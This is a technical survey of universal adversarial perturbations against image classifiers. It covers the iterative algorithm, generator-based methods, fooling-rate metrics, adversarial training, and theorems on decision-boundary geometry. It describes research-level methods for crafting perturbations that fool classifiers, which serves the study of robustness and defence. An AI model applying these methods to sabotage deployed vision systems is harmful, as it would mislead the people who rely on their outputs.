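# Generative and distributional models of universal adversarial perturbations

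## Universal adversarial perturbations and the reasons for studying many of them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "golf ball" or "tabby cat". The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which have millions of internal numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example pictures. The network receives a colour image as a list of brightness values between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. Images in these experiments are usually 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Most experiments use ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, or CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes.

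An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that looks the same to a person but changes the label a classifier gives it. Attackers usually compute one for a single image, and it works only on that image. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small pattern that changes a classifier's prediction when added to most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that such patterns exist for six well-known ImageNet networks. For each network, they computed a nearly invisible pattern and added it to 50,000 images not used to compute it. This changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on the network.

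Later researchers tried to find many perturbations at once. Their main tool is a generator, a neural network that turns a list of random numbers (the latent vector) into a perturbation, so that each new vector should give a new perturbation.

### Size limits and the formal definition

The perturbation budget is the largest perturbation size that an experimenter allows. Experimenters usually measure size in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ size of a pattern is its largest change to any single pixel value, and the usual limit is 10 on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set that limit at 2,000. An average ImageNet picture has an ℓ∞ size of about 250 and an ℓ2 size of about 50,000, so both limits are roughly 4% of the picture's size.

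The two limits allow different patterns, though. The ℓ∞ limit allows a pattern to change every one of the 150,528 values by the full 10, which gives it a Euclidean length of about 3,880, nearly twice the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ2 limit allows large changes to a few pixels, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) found that their generator produced a bird-like shape in one corner of the image under the ℓ2 limit, but spread the change over the whole image under the ℓ∞ limit.

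In symbols, let $\hat{k}(x)$ be the label that the target model (the classifier under attack) gives to image $x$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution from which natural images come. A pattern $v$ is universal if

$$\|v\|_p \leq \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v)\neq\hat{k}(x)\big) \geq 1-\delta .$$

Here $\xi$ is the budget, $p$ is 2 or ∞, and $1-\delta$ is the share of images whose label has to change. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reasonably argues for the term "$(\delta,\xi)$-universal", because the property depends heavily on both numbers. A larger budget or a lower threshold $1-\delta$ admits more perturbations. The set of universal perturbations is therefore defined only for a given target model, budget and threshold.

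### The iterative algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build their pattern $v$ from a sample of images. Their main experiment uses 10,000 images, about ten per class. The pattern starts at zero.

1. Take the next image $x_i$ and add the current $v$. If the label already differs from the label of the clean image, move on.
2. If it does not, compute the smallest extra push $\Delta v_i$ that carries $x_i+v$ to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two labels tie.
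3. Add the push to $v$, then replace the sum by the nearest pattern within the budget. For ℓ2 this means scaling the whole pattern down; for ℓ∞ it means cutting every value back to the range from −10 to 10.
4. After a full pass through the sample, count how many labels change under $v$. Stop if the share has reached the target, and otherwise make another pass.

Most of the computation sits in step 2. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, write it out. The network gives each label a score, and the highest score wins. Call the current winner $c$. For every other label $k$, take the score gap $f'_k = f_k - f_c$ and the gradient of that gap, $w'_k = \nabla f_k - \nabla f_c$, which gives the direction in which $k$ gains on $c$ fastest. If scores changed in straight lines, the distance to a tie with $k$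 would be $|f'_k|/\|w'_k\|_2$. The algorithm picks the label $\hat{l}$ with the shortest distance and pushes straight towards it:

$$\Delta v_i = \frac{|f'_{\hat{l}}|}{\|w'_{\hat{l}}\|_2^2}\, w'_{\hat{l}} .$$

This is an approximation because real classifier scores are nonlinear, and a change to the perturbation that works for one image can undo an earlier success on another. Several passes over the images help for both reasons.

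The procedure stops at the first universal pattern that meets both conditions, rather than searching for the best or smallest one. Which pattern it finds depends on the order of the images, and the authors point out that reshuffling the sample gives a different result.

The sample can also be small. A pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of the labels that GoogLeNet (an ImageNet network) gave to unseen photographs. Random noise is much less effective than a computed pattern. On another network, CaffeNet, random patterns of length 2,000 changed 10% of the labels, while a computed pattern of the same length changed 85%.

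### Two measures of success

The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes under the perturbation. The error rate under attack is the share of perturbed images that the model misclassifies, including those it already misclassified without the perturbation. Papers report one or the other, and the two are easy to confuse.

A zero perturbation separates them. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, attacked a VGG-19 network that labels 71% of clean ImageNet test pictures correctly. Add a pattern of all zeros and no label changes, so the fooling rate is 0%. The error rate is already 29%. With a real perturbation each image falls into one of five groups:

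| Clean label → perturbed label | Adds to fooling rate | Adds to error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | no | no |
| Right → wrong | yes | yes |
| Wrong → same wrong label | no | yes |
| Wrong → different wrong label | yes | yes |
| Wrong → right | yes | no |

The difference between error rate and fooling rate can matter. Hayes and Danezis report an error rate of 84.6% for their generator against VGG-19 under the ℓ∞ limit. Given the 29% baseline, the fooling rate could be anywhere from about 56%, if the pattern leaves every existing mistake unchanged, to 100%, though it is probably far from both ends. An appendix to the same paper compares the 0.846 with 0.801 for Poursaeed and colleagues and 0.838 for a third method, and labels all three as error rates. But the second and third numbers match the *fooling* rates originally published for those methods on VGG-19. Because the comparison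 mixes two measures, the lead of less than one point over the third method doesn't show which is stronger.

Poursaeed and colleagues observe that the two measures track each other when the model is accurate on clean images. This holds better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet; the three CIFAR-10 networks that Hayes and Danezis tested had error rates of 5% to 9% on clean images.

### Attackers and defenders

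The iterative algorithm needs gradients, so it requires white-box access, which *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) defines as full access to the target model's architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker, who knows neither, can compute a perturbation on another network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also succeeds against a model it was not made for. This hope is reasonable because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a perturbation computed on VGG-19 changed more than 53% of the labels on each of five other ImageNet networks. Most of this work counts any changed label as a success. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce the specific label the attacker chose beforehand.

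The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the defender trains the model on perturbed inputs together with their correct labels. Hayes and Danezis write the training loss as

$$\alpha\, L(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta,x+\delta',y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct label, $\delta'$ for the perturbation and $\alpha$ for the weight on clean images.

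A defended model may well resist the patterns it was trained on. The harder test is an adaptive attack, in which someone who knows the defence designs a new attack against the defended model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the first such test and found that a new pattern still fooled a retrained network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining.

### Why one pattern is not enough

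That result is one motive for studying the whole family, because a defence has to hold against patterns the defender never saw. *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the third method in the VGG-19 comparison, makes the case more generally. It reports that methods that craft one perturbation at a time produce "very close perturbations" across repeated runs, whatever the starting point or the order of the data. Each run therefore proves that a universal perturbation exists for the target model but gives very little information about the model's other universal perturbations.

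Their evidence is a picture showing several patterns from the iterative algorithm for GoogLeNet, which do look alike, next to more varied ones from their own generator. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already examined the same algorithm on the same network and called its patterns diverse. They compared five patterns from reshuffled samples using the normalised inner product, which is 1 for patterns that point the same way and 0 for patterns at right angles. No pair exceeded 0.1, which means that the angle between any two patterns was at least 84 degrees.

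Perturbations from repeated runs can look alike and still have small inner products. Shifting a pattern of fine regular stripes sideways by a quarter of its period reduces its inner product with the original to zero, although a viewer would call it the same texture. The 0.1 bound is also weak evidence of difference, because two random lists of 150,528 numbers typically have a normalized inner product of about 0.003 in size, so a value near 0.1 would still mean far more overlap than chance. Repeated runs do produce a similar visual style, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues themselves write of "a similar pattern", but the claim that the runs land in nearly the same place among all possible pixel patterns is too strong. Neither the visual similarity nor the inner products show whether the patterns also differ in their effect on the classifier.

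Mopuri and colleagues name four uses for a learned distribution of perturbations. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2020 survey by Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, repeats them with small changes.

- Insight into the model. Many patterns against one classifier could reveal which of its weaknesses recur, provided that the sample represents the family.
- Understanding of transfer. With one pattern a researcher learns whether it carries over to another network. With hundreds, one can ask what the successful ones have in common. In Chaubey and colleagues' version the benefit becomes easier transfer, which is a benefit to the attacker.
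- Prevention of black-box attacks. Presumably a defender who understood transfer could block it. Neither paper explains how, and this is the thinnest of the four claims.
- Cheap, varied data for adversarial training. Here the argument is concrete. The iterative algorithm starts from zero for every new pattern and works through thousands of images. A trained generator needs one pass through a network, which Poursaeed and colleagues put in the order of milliseconds.

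Perturbations that take little compute to generate are still appealing. *The Power of Many* (2025) describes a generator whose weights are frozen after its own training, so that it can supply perturbed images for the robust training of other models. But this generator takes an image as input and produces a perturbation specific to that image, so its outputs are not universal in the sense above.

Attack strength is a poor reason to prefer a generator over direct optimisation. Weng and colleagues compared optimising a pattern directly with training a network to produce it, under consistent training settings and the usual ℓ∞ limit of 10, and found no significant difference in fooling rate. Someone who needs one good pattern can compute it directly, as *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) does with an evolutionary search, which improves a population of candidates by selection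 and mutation. A generator might produce varied patterns with little computation, so the case for using one depends on whether the patterns really differ.

### Three things called "the distribution"

Papers on this subject speak of "the distribution of universal perturbations" and mean at least three different objects.

One is the family itself, the set of all perturbations that work. Mopuri and colleagues call it $\Delta$ and include every pattern that stays under the ℓ∞ budget and changes the target model's label on natural images. They describe $\Delta$ as a distribution, but their definition assigns no probabilities to its members, so it is only a set, and nobody can list everything in it. Its membership depends on the target model, the budget, and a threshold for how many images must change label. Their definition omits the threshold, while Poursaeed and colleagues include the words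 "for most" in theirs.

A generator fed random latent vectors defines a probability distribution over patterns, producing some more often than others. Those frequencies come from the network's design and training and need not reflect anything about $\Delta$. Mopuri and colleagues use ten-dimensional latent vectors, so their generator's outputs can fill at most a ten-dimensional surface in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Unless the family is equally low-dimensional, the generator cannot produce most of it. Their high average fooling rate over 100 outputs is good evidence that the outputs typically belong to the family, but it does not measure how much of the family the generator misses.

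The third object needs no trained generator. A researcher computes a modest number of special directions from the target model, takes random combinations of them, and scales each combination to the budget. The directions span a subspace, and the researcher specifies the distribution over it in advance. In the 2016 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew such a pattern from a subspace of 100 directions for CaffeNet, and it fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images. This is almost four times the rate for random noise, but the usual definition of a universal perturbation requires fooling the network on most images, so that pattern would not qualify. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) used a different choice of directions, and random draws reached a fooling rate of nearly 85% on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10.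 The examples displayed in the paper have pairwise inner products below 0.1.

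## Mathematical arguments that universal perturbations form a family

In a 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to prove that a classifier has many universal perturbations, starting from the shape of its decision boundary near natural images. One theorem covers boundaries that are flat there, and the other covers boundaries that curve. The analysis appeared at ICLR in 2018 under a different title, *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations* (Moosavi Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018).

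For an image $x$, let $r(x)$ be the shortest perturbation that carries $x$ to the boundary. Its length is the distance to the boundary, and its direction is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where they meet. Both theorems assume that $r(x)$ has Euclidean length 1 for every image, though the paper describes the extension to unequal distances as straightforward. Every length below is therefore a multiple of that distance. No perturbation shorter than 1 can fool the classifier on any image, and a universal perturbation of length 2 would be remarkably short.

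### Flat boundaries

Suppose that the boundary near each image is a flat wall. A perturbation $v$ crosses the wall if its component along $r(x)$ is at least 1. Different images face different walls, so one $v$ can cross most of them only if the walls have something in common. The theorem assumes that the vectors $r(x)$ lie almost entirely in one subspace $S$ of $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is much smaller than the number of pixel values $d$. "Almost entirely" means that the part of $r(x)$ inside $S$ has length at least $1-\xi$, for almost all images. Then for any $\delta$ there is a $v$ with

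$$\|v\|_2 \leq \frac{\sqrt{em}}{\delta(1-\xi)}$$

such that, for at least a share $1-\delta$ of images, the label changes under $v$ or under $-v$. Here $e$ is the constant 2.718.

The factor $\sqrt{m}$ arises because a random direction in $m$ dimensions has a component of roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$ along any fixed line. A random vector from $S$ therefore needs a length of about $\sqrt{m}$ before its component along $r(x)$ typically reaches 1. The factor $1/\delta$ accounts for the images for which the random vector is nearly parallel to the decision boundary.

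Because the theorem says "under $v$ or under $-v$", it gives a universal direction, not a universal perturbation in the usual sense. In a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary is flat, and images of the two classes must be pushed in opposite directions to cross it. A vector perpendicular to the boundary fools the classifier on every image if the attacker may choose the sign for each one. With a fixed sign, it works on only one class, which is half the images when the classes are balanced. If $v$ or $-v$ works on 90% of images, the better of the two works on at least 45%, and the flat model does not guarantee a higher rate.

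With $\delta=0.1$, $m=100$ and $\xi=0$, the bound is about 165. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare such lengths with random noise, which starts to reach the boundary at a length of about $\sqrt{d}$. For a 32×32 colour image, $d$ is 3,072 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. The guaranteed perturbation is three times as long, so the theorem does not establish that a small universal direction exists for such images. At $\delta=0.1$, the bound drops below 55 only if $m$ is 11 or less.

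This comparison makes the theorem look slightly weaker than it is. Under a flat boundary, noise of length 55 succeeds (with either sign) on only about a third of images, and noise would need a length of about 440 to succeed on 90%. The bound is also loose. A direct calculation with the normal distribution shows that random draws from a 100-dimensional subspace need a length of only about 80 to succeed on 90% of images. The shared subspace therefore reduces the required length by a factor of $\sqrt{d/m}$, or about 5.5. But 80 is still very large compared with the image's distance of 1 from the boundary.

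Linear classifiers fit the assumptions exactly. With $L$ classes, the boundary between two classes is perpendicular to the difference between their weight vectors, and these differences span at most $L-1$ dimensions. For ten classes, the bound is about 49. For deep networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the boundary normals roughly span a subspace, but it has more dimensions than there are classes. They conclude that the flat model cannot fully explain why deep networks are so vulnerable.

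### Curved boundaries

The second theorem lets the decision boundary curve around the image, which makes the boundary easier to reach. A perturbation parallel to a flat boundary never reaches it, but if the boundary curves towards the image, the same perturbation will cross it if it is large enough.

To make this exact, take the score gap between the image's label and the label across the boundary. Let $H$ be the matrix of its second derivatives at the nearest boundary point, and $\alpha$ the length of its gradient there. The theorem assumes a shared subspace $S$ of $m$ dimensions with the following property. For almost every image, a random direction $v$ in $S$ satisfies

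$$\alpha^{-1}\,u^{T}Hu \;\geq\; \kappa\,\|u\|_2^2 \quad\text{for every } u \text{ in the plane of } r(x) \text{ and } v,$$

with probability at least $1-\beta$. The number $\kappa$ measures how sharply the boundary bends. The theorem then gives a vector $v$ of length at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}\;\frac{1}{\kappa}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

that changes the label on at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of images. This time $v$ keeps one sign for all images, so it is a universal perturbation in the full sense.

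The proof for a single image is short. Write $r$ for $r(x)$ and consider a perturbation $\rho v$, where $v$ has length 1. Under the assumption, the label changes whenever

$$\kappa\rho^2 \;-\; (1-\kappa) \;+\; \rho\,(1-2\kappa)\,v^{T}r \;\geq\; 0 .$$

(The paper's definition of the curved model states the underlying inequality the wrong way round, but its proof uses this direction.) The first term is the gain from curvature, which grows with the square of the length. The second is the distance to make up. The third depends on whether $v$ points towards the nearest boundary point or away from it. In a subspace of $m$ dimensions, this alignment is rarely much more than $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a modest extra length outweighs the third term.

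The size of the subspace therefore has opposite effects in the two theorems. A larger subspace makes the component of $v$ along $r(x)$ smaller. This hurts when the boundary is flat, because that component is necessary, and helps when the boundary is curved, because the component only interferes.

Geometrically, the inequality means that in the plane spanned by $r(x)$ and $v$, the region with the image's own label must lie inside a disc of radius $1/(2\kappa)$ that touches the boundary at the point nearest the image. (A caption in the paper gives the radius as $1/\kappa$, which does not match the inequality in the proof.) The sign of $v$ no longer matters because the disc is bounded, so both $v$ and $-v$ lead out of it.

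With $\kappa=0.5$, $m=100$ and $\delta=0.1$ the bound is about 1.9, compared with 165 for the flat model. The value $\kappa=0.5$ is extreme, however. The disc then has radius 1 and its centre is the image itself, so every direction in the plane reaches the boundary by length 1. A larger $\kappa$ is impossible, because the disc would cut into the ball of radius 1 around the image, where by assumption no label changes. Smaller values weaken the bound quickly:

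| $\kappa$ | Radius of the disc | Bound on length ($m=100$, $\delta=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 276 |

The bound falls below the noise scale of 55 once $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.006. Whether the theorem explains real perturbations therefore depends on how strongly the decision boundaries of trained networks curve, which has to be measured.

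### From one perturbation to a family

Both theorems assert only that some $v$ exists. The proofs deliver more, because of the way they find it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not construct a particular vector. They draw $v$ at random from the sphere of radius $\rho$ in $S$ and ask for its average fooling rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{x}\big(\hat{k}(x+v)\neq\hat{k}(x)\big)\Big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{v}\big(\hat{k}(x+v)\neq\hat{k}(x)\big)\Big].$$

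The left side is the share of images that a perturbation fools, averaged over perturbations. The right side is the share of perturbations that fool an image, averaged over images. Both count the same pairs of image and perturbation, so they are equal. The right side is much easier to handle because the disc argument applies to one image at a time. If at least 90% of the directions fool each image, then the average direction fools at least 90% of the images. Some direction must fool at least the average share of images, which proves the theorem as stated.

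An average that high also limits how many directions can fail on many images. A direction's failure rate is the share of images it does not fool. If the mean failure rate is at most 10%, then by Markov's inequality at least half of the directions in the subspace fool 80% of images or more, and at least four in five fool half the images or more. Random draws from the subspace therefore yield universal perturbations without an optimiser.

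These perturbations cannot all be near-copies of one another. If 100 mutually perpendicular axes are chosen at random in a 100-dimensional subspace, each axis is a random direction, so on average at least 50 of them fool 80% of images. Some set of axes must therefore contain at least 50 universal perturbations, all at right angles to each other.

The result leaves three gaps. First, the theorem shows that most directions in $S$ are universal, but not that most universal perturbations lie in $S$, so it does not support Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' statement that universal perturbations "represent random vectors sampled from this subspace". Second, the proof counts any changed label as a success, so it does not rule out that fifty perpendicular patterns, though different in their pixels, all push images across the same boundary into the same wrong label. Third, the theorems bound Euclidean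 length, so they do not guarantee that a perturbation also meets an ℓ∞ limit, such as the one in Mopuri and colleagues' definition of the family.

### Objections to the assumptions

The proof barely depends on the conditions holding for almost all images. If they fail for a small fraction of images, the guaranteed average fooling rate falls in proportion to that fraction. For example, suppose the conditions fail completely for one image in ten, and random directions fool each of the others with probability 90%. The average fooling rate is still at least $0.9\times0.9$, or 81%.

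The quadratic model is more demanding because it has to describe the boundary everywhere within the radius $\rho$ of the image, not just at the nearest point. At $\kappa=0.1$, this region is more than five times as wide as the distance to the boundary. An accurate measurement of curvature at the nearest point does not guarantee that the model holds throughout the region. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) state the same condition when they build on the theorem in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*.

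Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues informally describe the assumption as positive curvature along most directions in $S$, but the formula applies to every $u$ in the plane, including $r(x)$ itself. An image moved directly away from its nearest boundary point must therefore meet another boundary within a distance of $1/\kappa-1$, which is 9 when $\kappa=0.1$. Ordinary measures of curvature do not test this because they cover only directions along the boundary. The theorem probably does not need this requirement. If the score gap had no second-order term in the direction of $r(x)$ and curved only along the boundary, the same calculation would still work and give a similar length.

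Another difficulty is that many image classifiers have no curvature in the formula's sense, because they are built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The scores of such a network are piecewise linear, so its boundary consists of flat facets joined at creases. The second-derivative matrix $H$ is zero on the facets and undefined at the creases, so the assumption, read literally, fails for every positive $\kappa$.

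The proof still holds, because it uses $H$ only to conclude that the image's region lies inside a disc, and a polygon with straight sides can lie inside a disc. One can assume enclosure in a disc directly, without mentioning derivatives, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. That assumption is hard to check, however, because a matrix of second derivatives does not capture how facets fit together over a distance.

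*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) names two limitations of the 2017 theory. The first, which is fair, is that the theory defines curvature through the closest boundary point of an arbitrary image, which is hard to verify in practice. The second is that the perturbation must come from a subspace that aligns with the model's gradients across all images. This requirement applies to the flat theorem, but the curved theorem places no condition on the normals, as the 2017 paper points out.

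### Bounds from gradients and from volume

Dohmatob and colleagues replace these conditions with quantities that a researcher can estimate from held-out images. They consider two-class models with a score $f(x)$, and attack only the images with a positive score. Two quantities matter. One is the margin, the score divided by the length of its gradient, which estimates the distance to the boundary. The other is alignment. A subspace $V$ is "adversarially viable" at level $(\alpha,\delta)$ if, for at least a share $1-\delta$ of images, the part of the unit gradient that lies in $V$ has length at least $\alpha$. When gradients change smoothly and the budget $\varepsilon$ is not too large, the fooling rate of $V$ is at least

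$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{margin} \leq \alpha\varepsilon/2\big)-\delta-\gamma ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of images at which the gradient is too weak to use. A second version, for models whose gradient is nearly constant around each image, covers wide ReLU networks with random weights in all layers but the last.

A good subspace can be found by collecting the gradient directions at many images and computing the principal axes of their spread. If the first axis accounts for 90% of the total spread, it is viable at $\alpha=0.5$ with $\delta$ of about 0.13. The bound implies that a step of length $\varepsilon$ along this axis fools at least the share of images with a margin below $\varepsilon/4$, less 13 percentage points and $\gamma$. The authors tested this on two-layer networks with simulated data and on a LeNet trained to tell handwritten 0s from 8s, computing the leading axis from 1,000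 examples. That axis dominated the others in each model, the fooling rate rose quickly with the budget, and the measured rates stayed above the predicted minimum.

These results support the flat picture, but in a favorable setting. A two-class model has only one boundary, so its gradients are more likely to align. The definition of fooling rate also favors the attacker, who may choose the best point in the subspace for each image separately. In a subspace of several dimensions, this yields a different perturbation for each image, and even along a single axis the sign and length may vary. The bounds therefore apply at best to universal directions and do not establish a family of fixed vectors.

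Another theorem in the same paper does cover fixed vectors, and it does not use gradients. Suppose the images with one label evenly fill a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. If the ball is shifted by $\varepsilon$ in any direction, at least $1-e^{-\varepsilon^2 d/8}$ of its points leave the original region. For $d=3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is almost 98%. The share is so large because in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the shifted ball overlaps very little with the original. Dohmatob and colleagues extend the result to any closed and bounded region, with a weaker constant, using an inequality that compares the region with a ball of equal volume.

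In the ball case, the family of universal perturbations contains every direction. Direction matters in real classifiers, however, because random patterns are much weaker than computed ones of the same length. The ball result misses this because it assumes that images fill their region evenly. The authors conjecture that a density bounded away from zero would be enough, but that still spreads images through the whole region, whereas natural photographs are a tiny and highly structured part of the pixel patterns that a network would give the same label.

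### Proofs about two-layer ReLU networks

The results so far make assumptions about the boundary without explaining why a network's boundary would satisfy them. Other work studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which are simple enough to analyse directly.

Even an untrained network of this kind has a universal direction. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) identifies it as $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$, the sum of the units' input weights $w_\ell$, each multiplied by the unit's output weight $a_\ell$. This sum does not depend on the image. The gradient at a given image is the same sum restricted to the units that the image activates, which is about half of them. Random weight vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the full sum is about $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71.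 Gradients at different images therefore share a large component along one line, as the flat theorem requires, with $m=1$.

Training preserves part of this randomness. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies data that lie in a subspace $P$ of the input space. Each gradient update to a unit's input weights is a combination of training examples, so it lies in $P$, and the component of the weights perpendicular to $P$ keeps its initial value. Under certain assumptions, moving any point in $P$ far enough along the same perpendicular direction can flip its label, and only the distance needed depends on the point.

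Other proofs show that fitting the data creates a universal direction. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) considers networks whose output weights are all non-negative. For any data set, there is one direction that is adversarial for every such network that separates the data, at every point the network labels negative. This is plausible because non-negative output weights make the score convex, meaning that its slope along a straight line never decreases. The score rises from any negative training example to any positive one, so it must keep rising beyond the positive one, and a long enough step in the same direction from any starting point makes the score positive. Each such pair of examples gives a direction, so there are many, but this argument does not limit how long the step has to be.

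Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, do control the length. Their setting has $n$ training examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i=\pm1$, each example of length $\sqrt{d}$ and nearly perpendicular to the others. They use a known property of gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once it has classified all the examples correctly, it converges towards networks that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest margin relative to the size of the weights. They then prove that every such network has the same weakness. A multiple of the vector

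$$z=\sum_i y_i x_i$$

flips the label of every training example, subtracted from the positive ones and added to the negative ones. If both classes are of substantial size, the necessary length is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. With perfectly perpendicular examples and $n$ proportional to $d$, that is a constant, however large the images are. Yet the same data admit a network that resists perturbations of nearly $\sqrt{d}/4$, about 14 for 3,072 pixel values. Training simply doesn't find it.

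The vector $z$ depends only on the data, so it works against networks of any width and against every network of this type that the training might produce. This would explain transfer between them. The proof requires $n$ to be at most about a third of $d$, and far smaller when the examples overlap. Natural photographs overlap heavily because their pixel values are never negative. Vardi and colleagues report experiments in which the same perturbation flipped almost all labels even when the data set was much larger than the input dimension, so the effect seems to extend beyond the conditions of the proof.

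*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses how gradient descent trains a network on data that form $k$ clusters around perpendicular centres of length $\sqrt{d}$, with many clusters in each of two classes. A robust network would give each cluster its own unit. The paper proves that gradient descent from small initial weights instead makes each unit learn an average of cluster centres. A perturbation against that average acts on all the clusters at once, and a length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to fool the network, whereas the best network withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$. When the network is trained to name the cluster rather than the class, it learns separate features and reaches the best possible order of robustness. The weakness therefore comes from combining coarse labels with gradient descent, and can be avoided on the same data.

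These training proofs have firmer foundations than the curvature theorem, but they yield less variety. Each one identifies a single direction in input space, usually with a sign that depends on the label. Small variations of that direction may also work, but they stay close to it rather than spreading over a hundred perpendicular directions. The proofs may yield less variety because they cover only two-class classifiers, and a classifier with 1,000 labels has many more boundaries to cross.

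In a later paper, *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove that such a family exists for certain classification problems. Any ReLU network of fixed size has uncountably many universal perturbations, which can be arbitrarily small and change at most two input values. However, they are universal only in a weak sense, because they need to succeed on only $q$ of the training and test points. The theorem requires the total number of points to be at least a constant times $q^{3/2}$, multiplied by a factor that grows with the network. For a single hidden layer of 99 units and $q=100$, the minimum total is a million times that constant. If the constant were 1, the guarantee would cover at most one point in 10,000. Having uncountably many perturbations also doesn't show that they differ substantially, since they could all lie on one short line segment.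 The classification problems were also constructed so that the successful network relies on an unstable feature.

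## Measurements of what universal perturbations exploit in trained models

The curvature theorem applies to a trained network only if its decision boundary bends towards many images along the same directions. In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such directions. Other researchers studied the perturbations, which often look like textures or edges, to learn which visual features a network responds to.

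### Curvature shared between images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested LeNet on CIFAR-10. They took 100 training images and moved each image $x_i$ to the nearest point $z_i$ on the decision boundary. At each of these points they computed $H_{z_i}$, the matrix of second derivatives of the score gap, and averaged the results:

$$\overline{H} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} P_i\,H_{z_i}P_i .$$

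The matrix $P_i$ removes the component perpendicular to the boundary, so that only bending along the boundary counts. The eigenvectors of $\overline{H}$ are mutually perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue measures the average bending along its direction. If the boundary bends sharply towards one image and away from the next, the two contributions cancel. A large positive eigenvalue therefore means that the boundary bends towards the images on average along that direction. The $m$ directions with the largest eigenvalues span a subspace $S_c$.

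They then checked this subspace on 1,000 validation images not used to build it. At the boundary points of these images, the average curvature over random directions in $S_c$ was clearly positive when $m$ was small. This is weaker than the theorem's assumption of a minimum curvature for nearly every direction and image. Their printed formula also leaves out the division by the gradient's length, so readers can't put the measured values into the theorem's bound.

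The fooling test is more convincing. The researchers drew random vectors from $S_c$ and scaled them to one fifth of the length at which random noise fools most images. When $m$ was small, these vectors fooled nearly 85% of the validation images. That is comparable to the iterative algorithm, which by their count needs at least 2,000 training images to do as well. Curvature measured at 100 images was therefore enough to produce working perturbations by random sampling, whether or not the theorem's assumptions hold.

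The inner products between the displayed draws are all below 0.1, which hints at the size of this family. Two random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions typically have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so values that low for every pair suggest a subspace of roughly 100 dimensions or more, unless the examples were picked for their variety.

For comparison, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a second subspace from the boundary normals. They collected the vectors $r(x)$ for the training images and kept the directions that account for most of their spread. Random vectors of the same length from this subspace fooled fewer images than those from the first. If the boundaries were flat, the normals would be the directions that matter, so vectors from the second subspace should have fooled more images.

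These results show that curved directions are sufficient to fool LeNet, but not that other universal perturbations rely on them. To test that, the paper took perturbations from the 2016 iterative algorithm, for LeNet and for the ImageNet network CaffeNet, and plotted slices of the decision boundary in the plane spanned by $r(x)$ and the perturbation. The boundary bent strongly towards the image, although the algorithm never computes curvature. In slices along random directions, it was almost flat. These plots are the only evidence in the main experiments that the link between curvature and universal perturbations extends to ImageNet, and they cover a handful of images.

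### Directions that the model uses to classify

Jetley and colleagues repeated the curvature calculation one class at a time to see what else the network does with the directions the calculation finds. To study the class "frog", they took images that the network assigns to other classes and pushed each one to its boundary with "frog" using DeepFool, which also supplies the smallest push in step 2 of the iterative algorithm. They then averaged the second derivatives at these points and extracted the eigenvectors as before.

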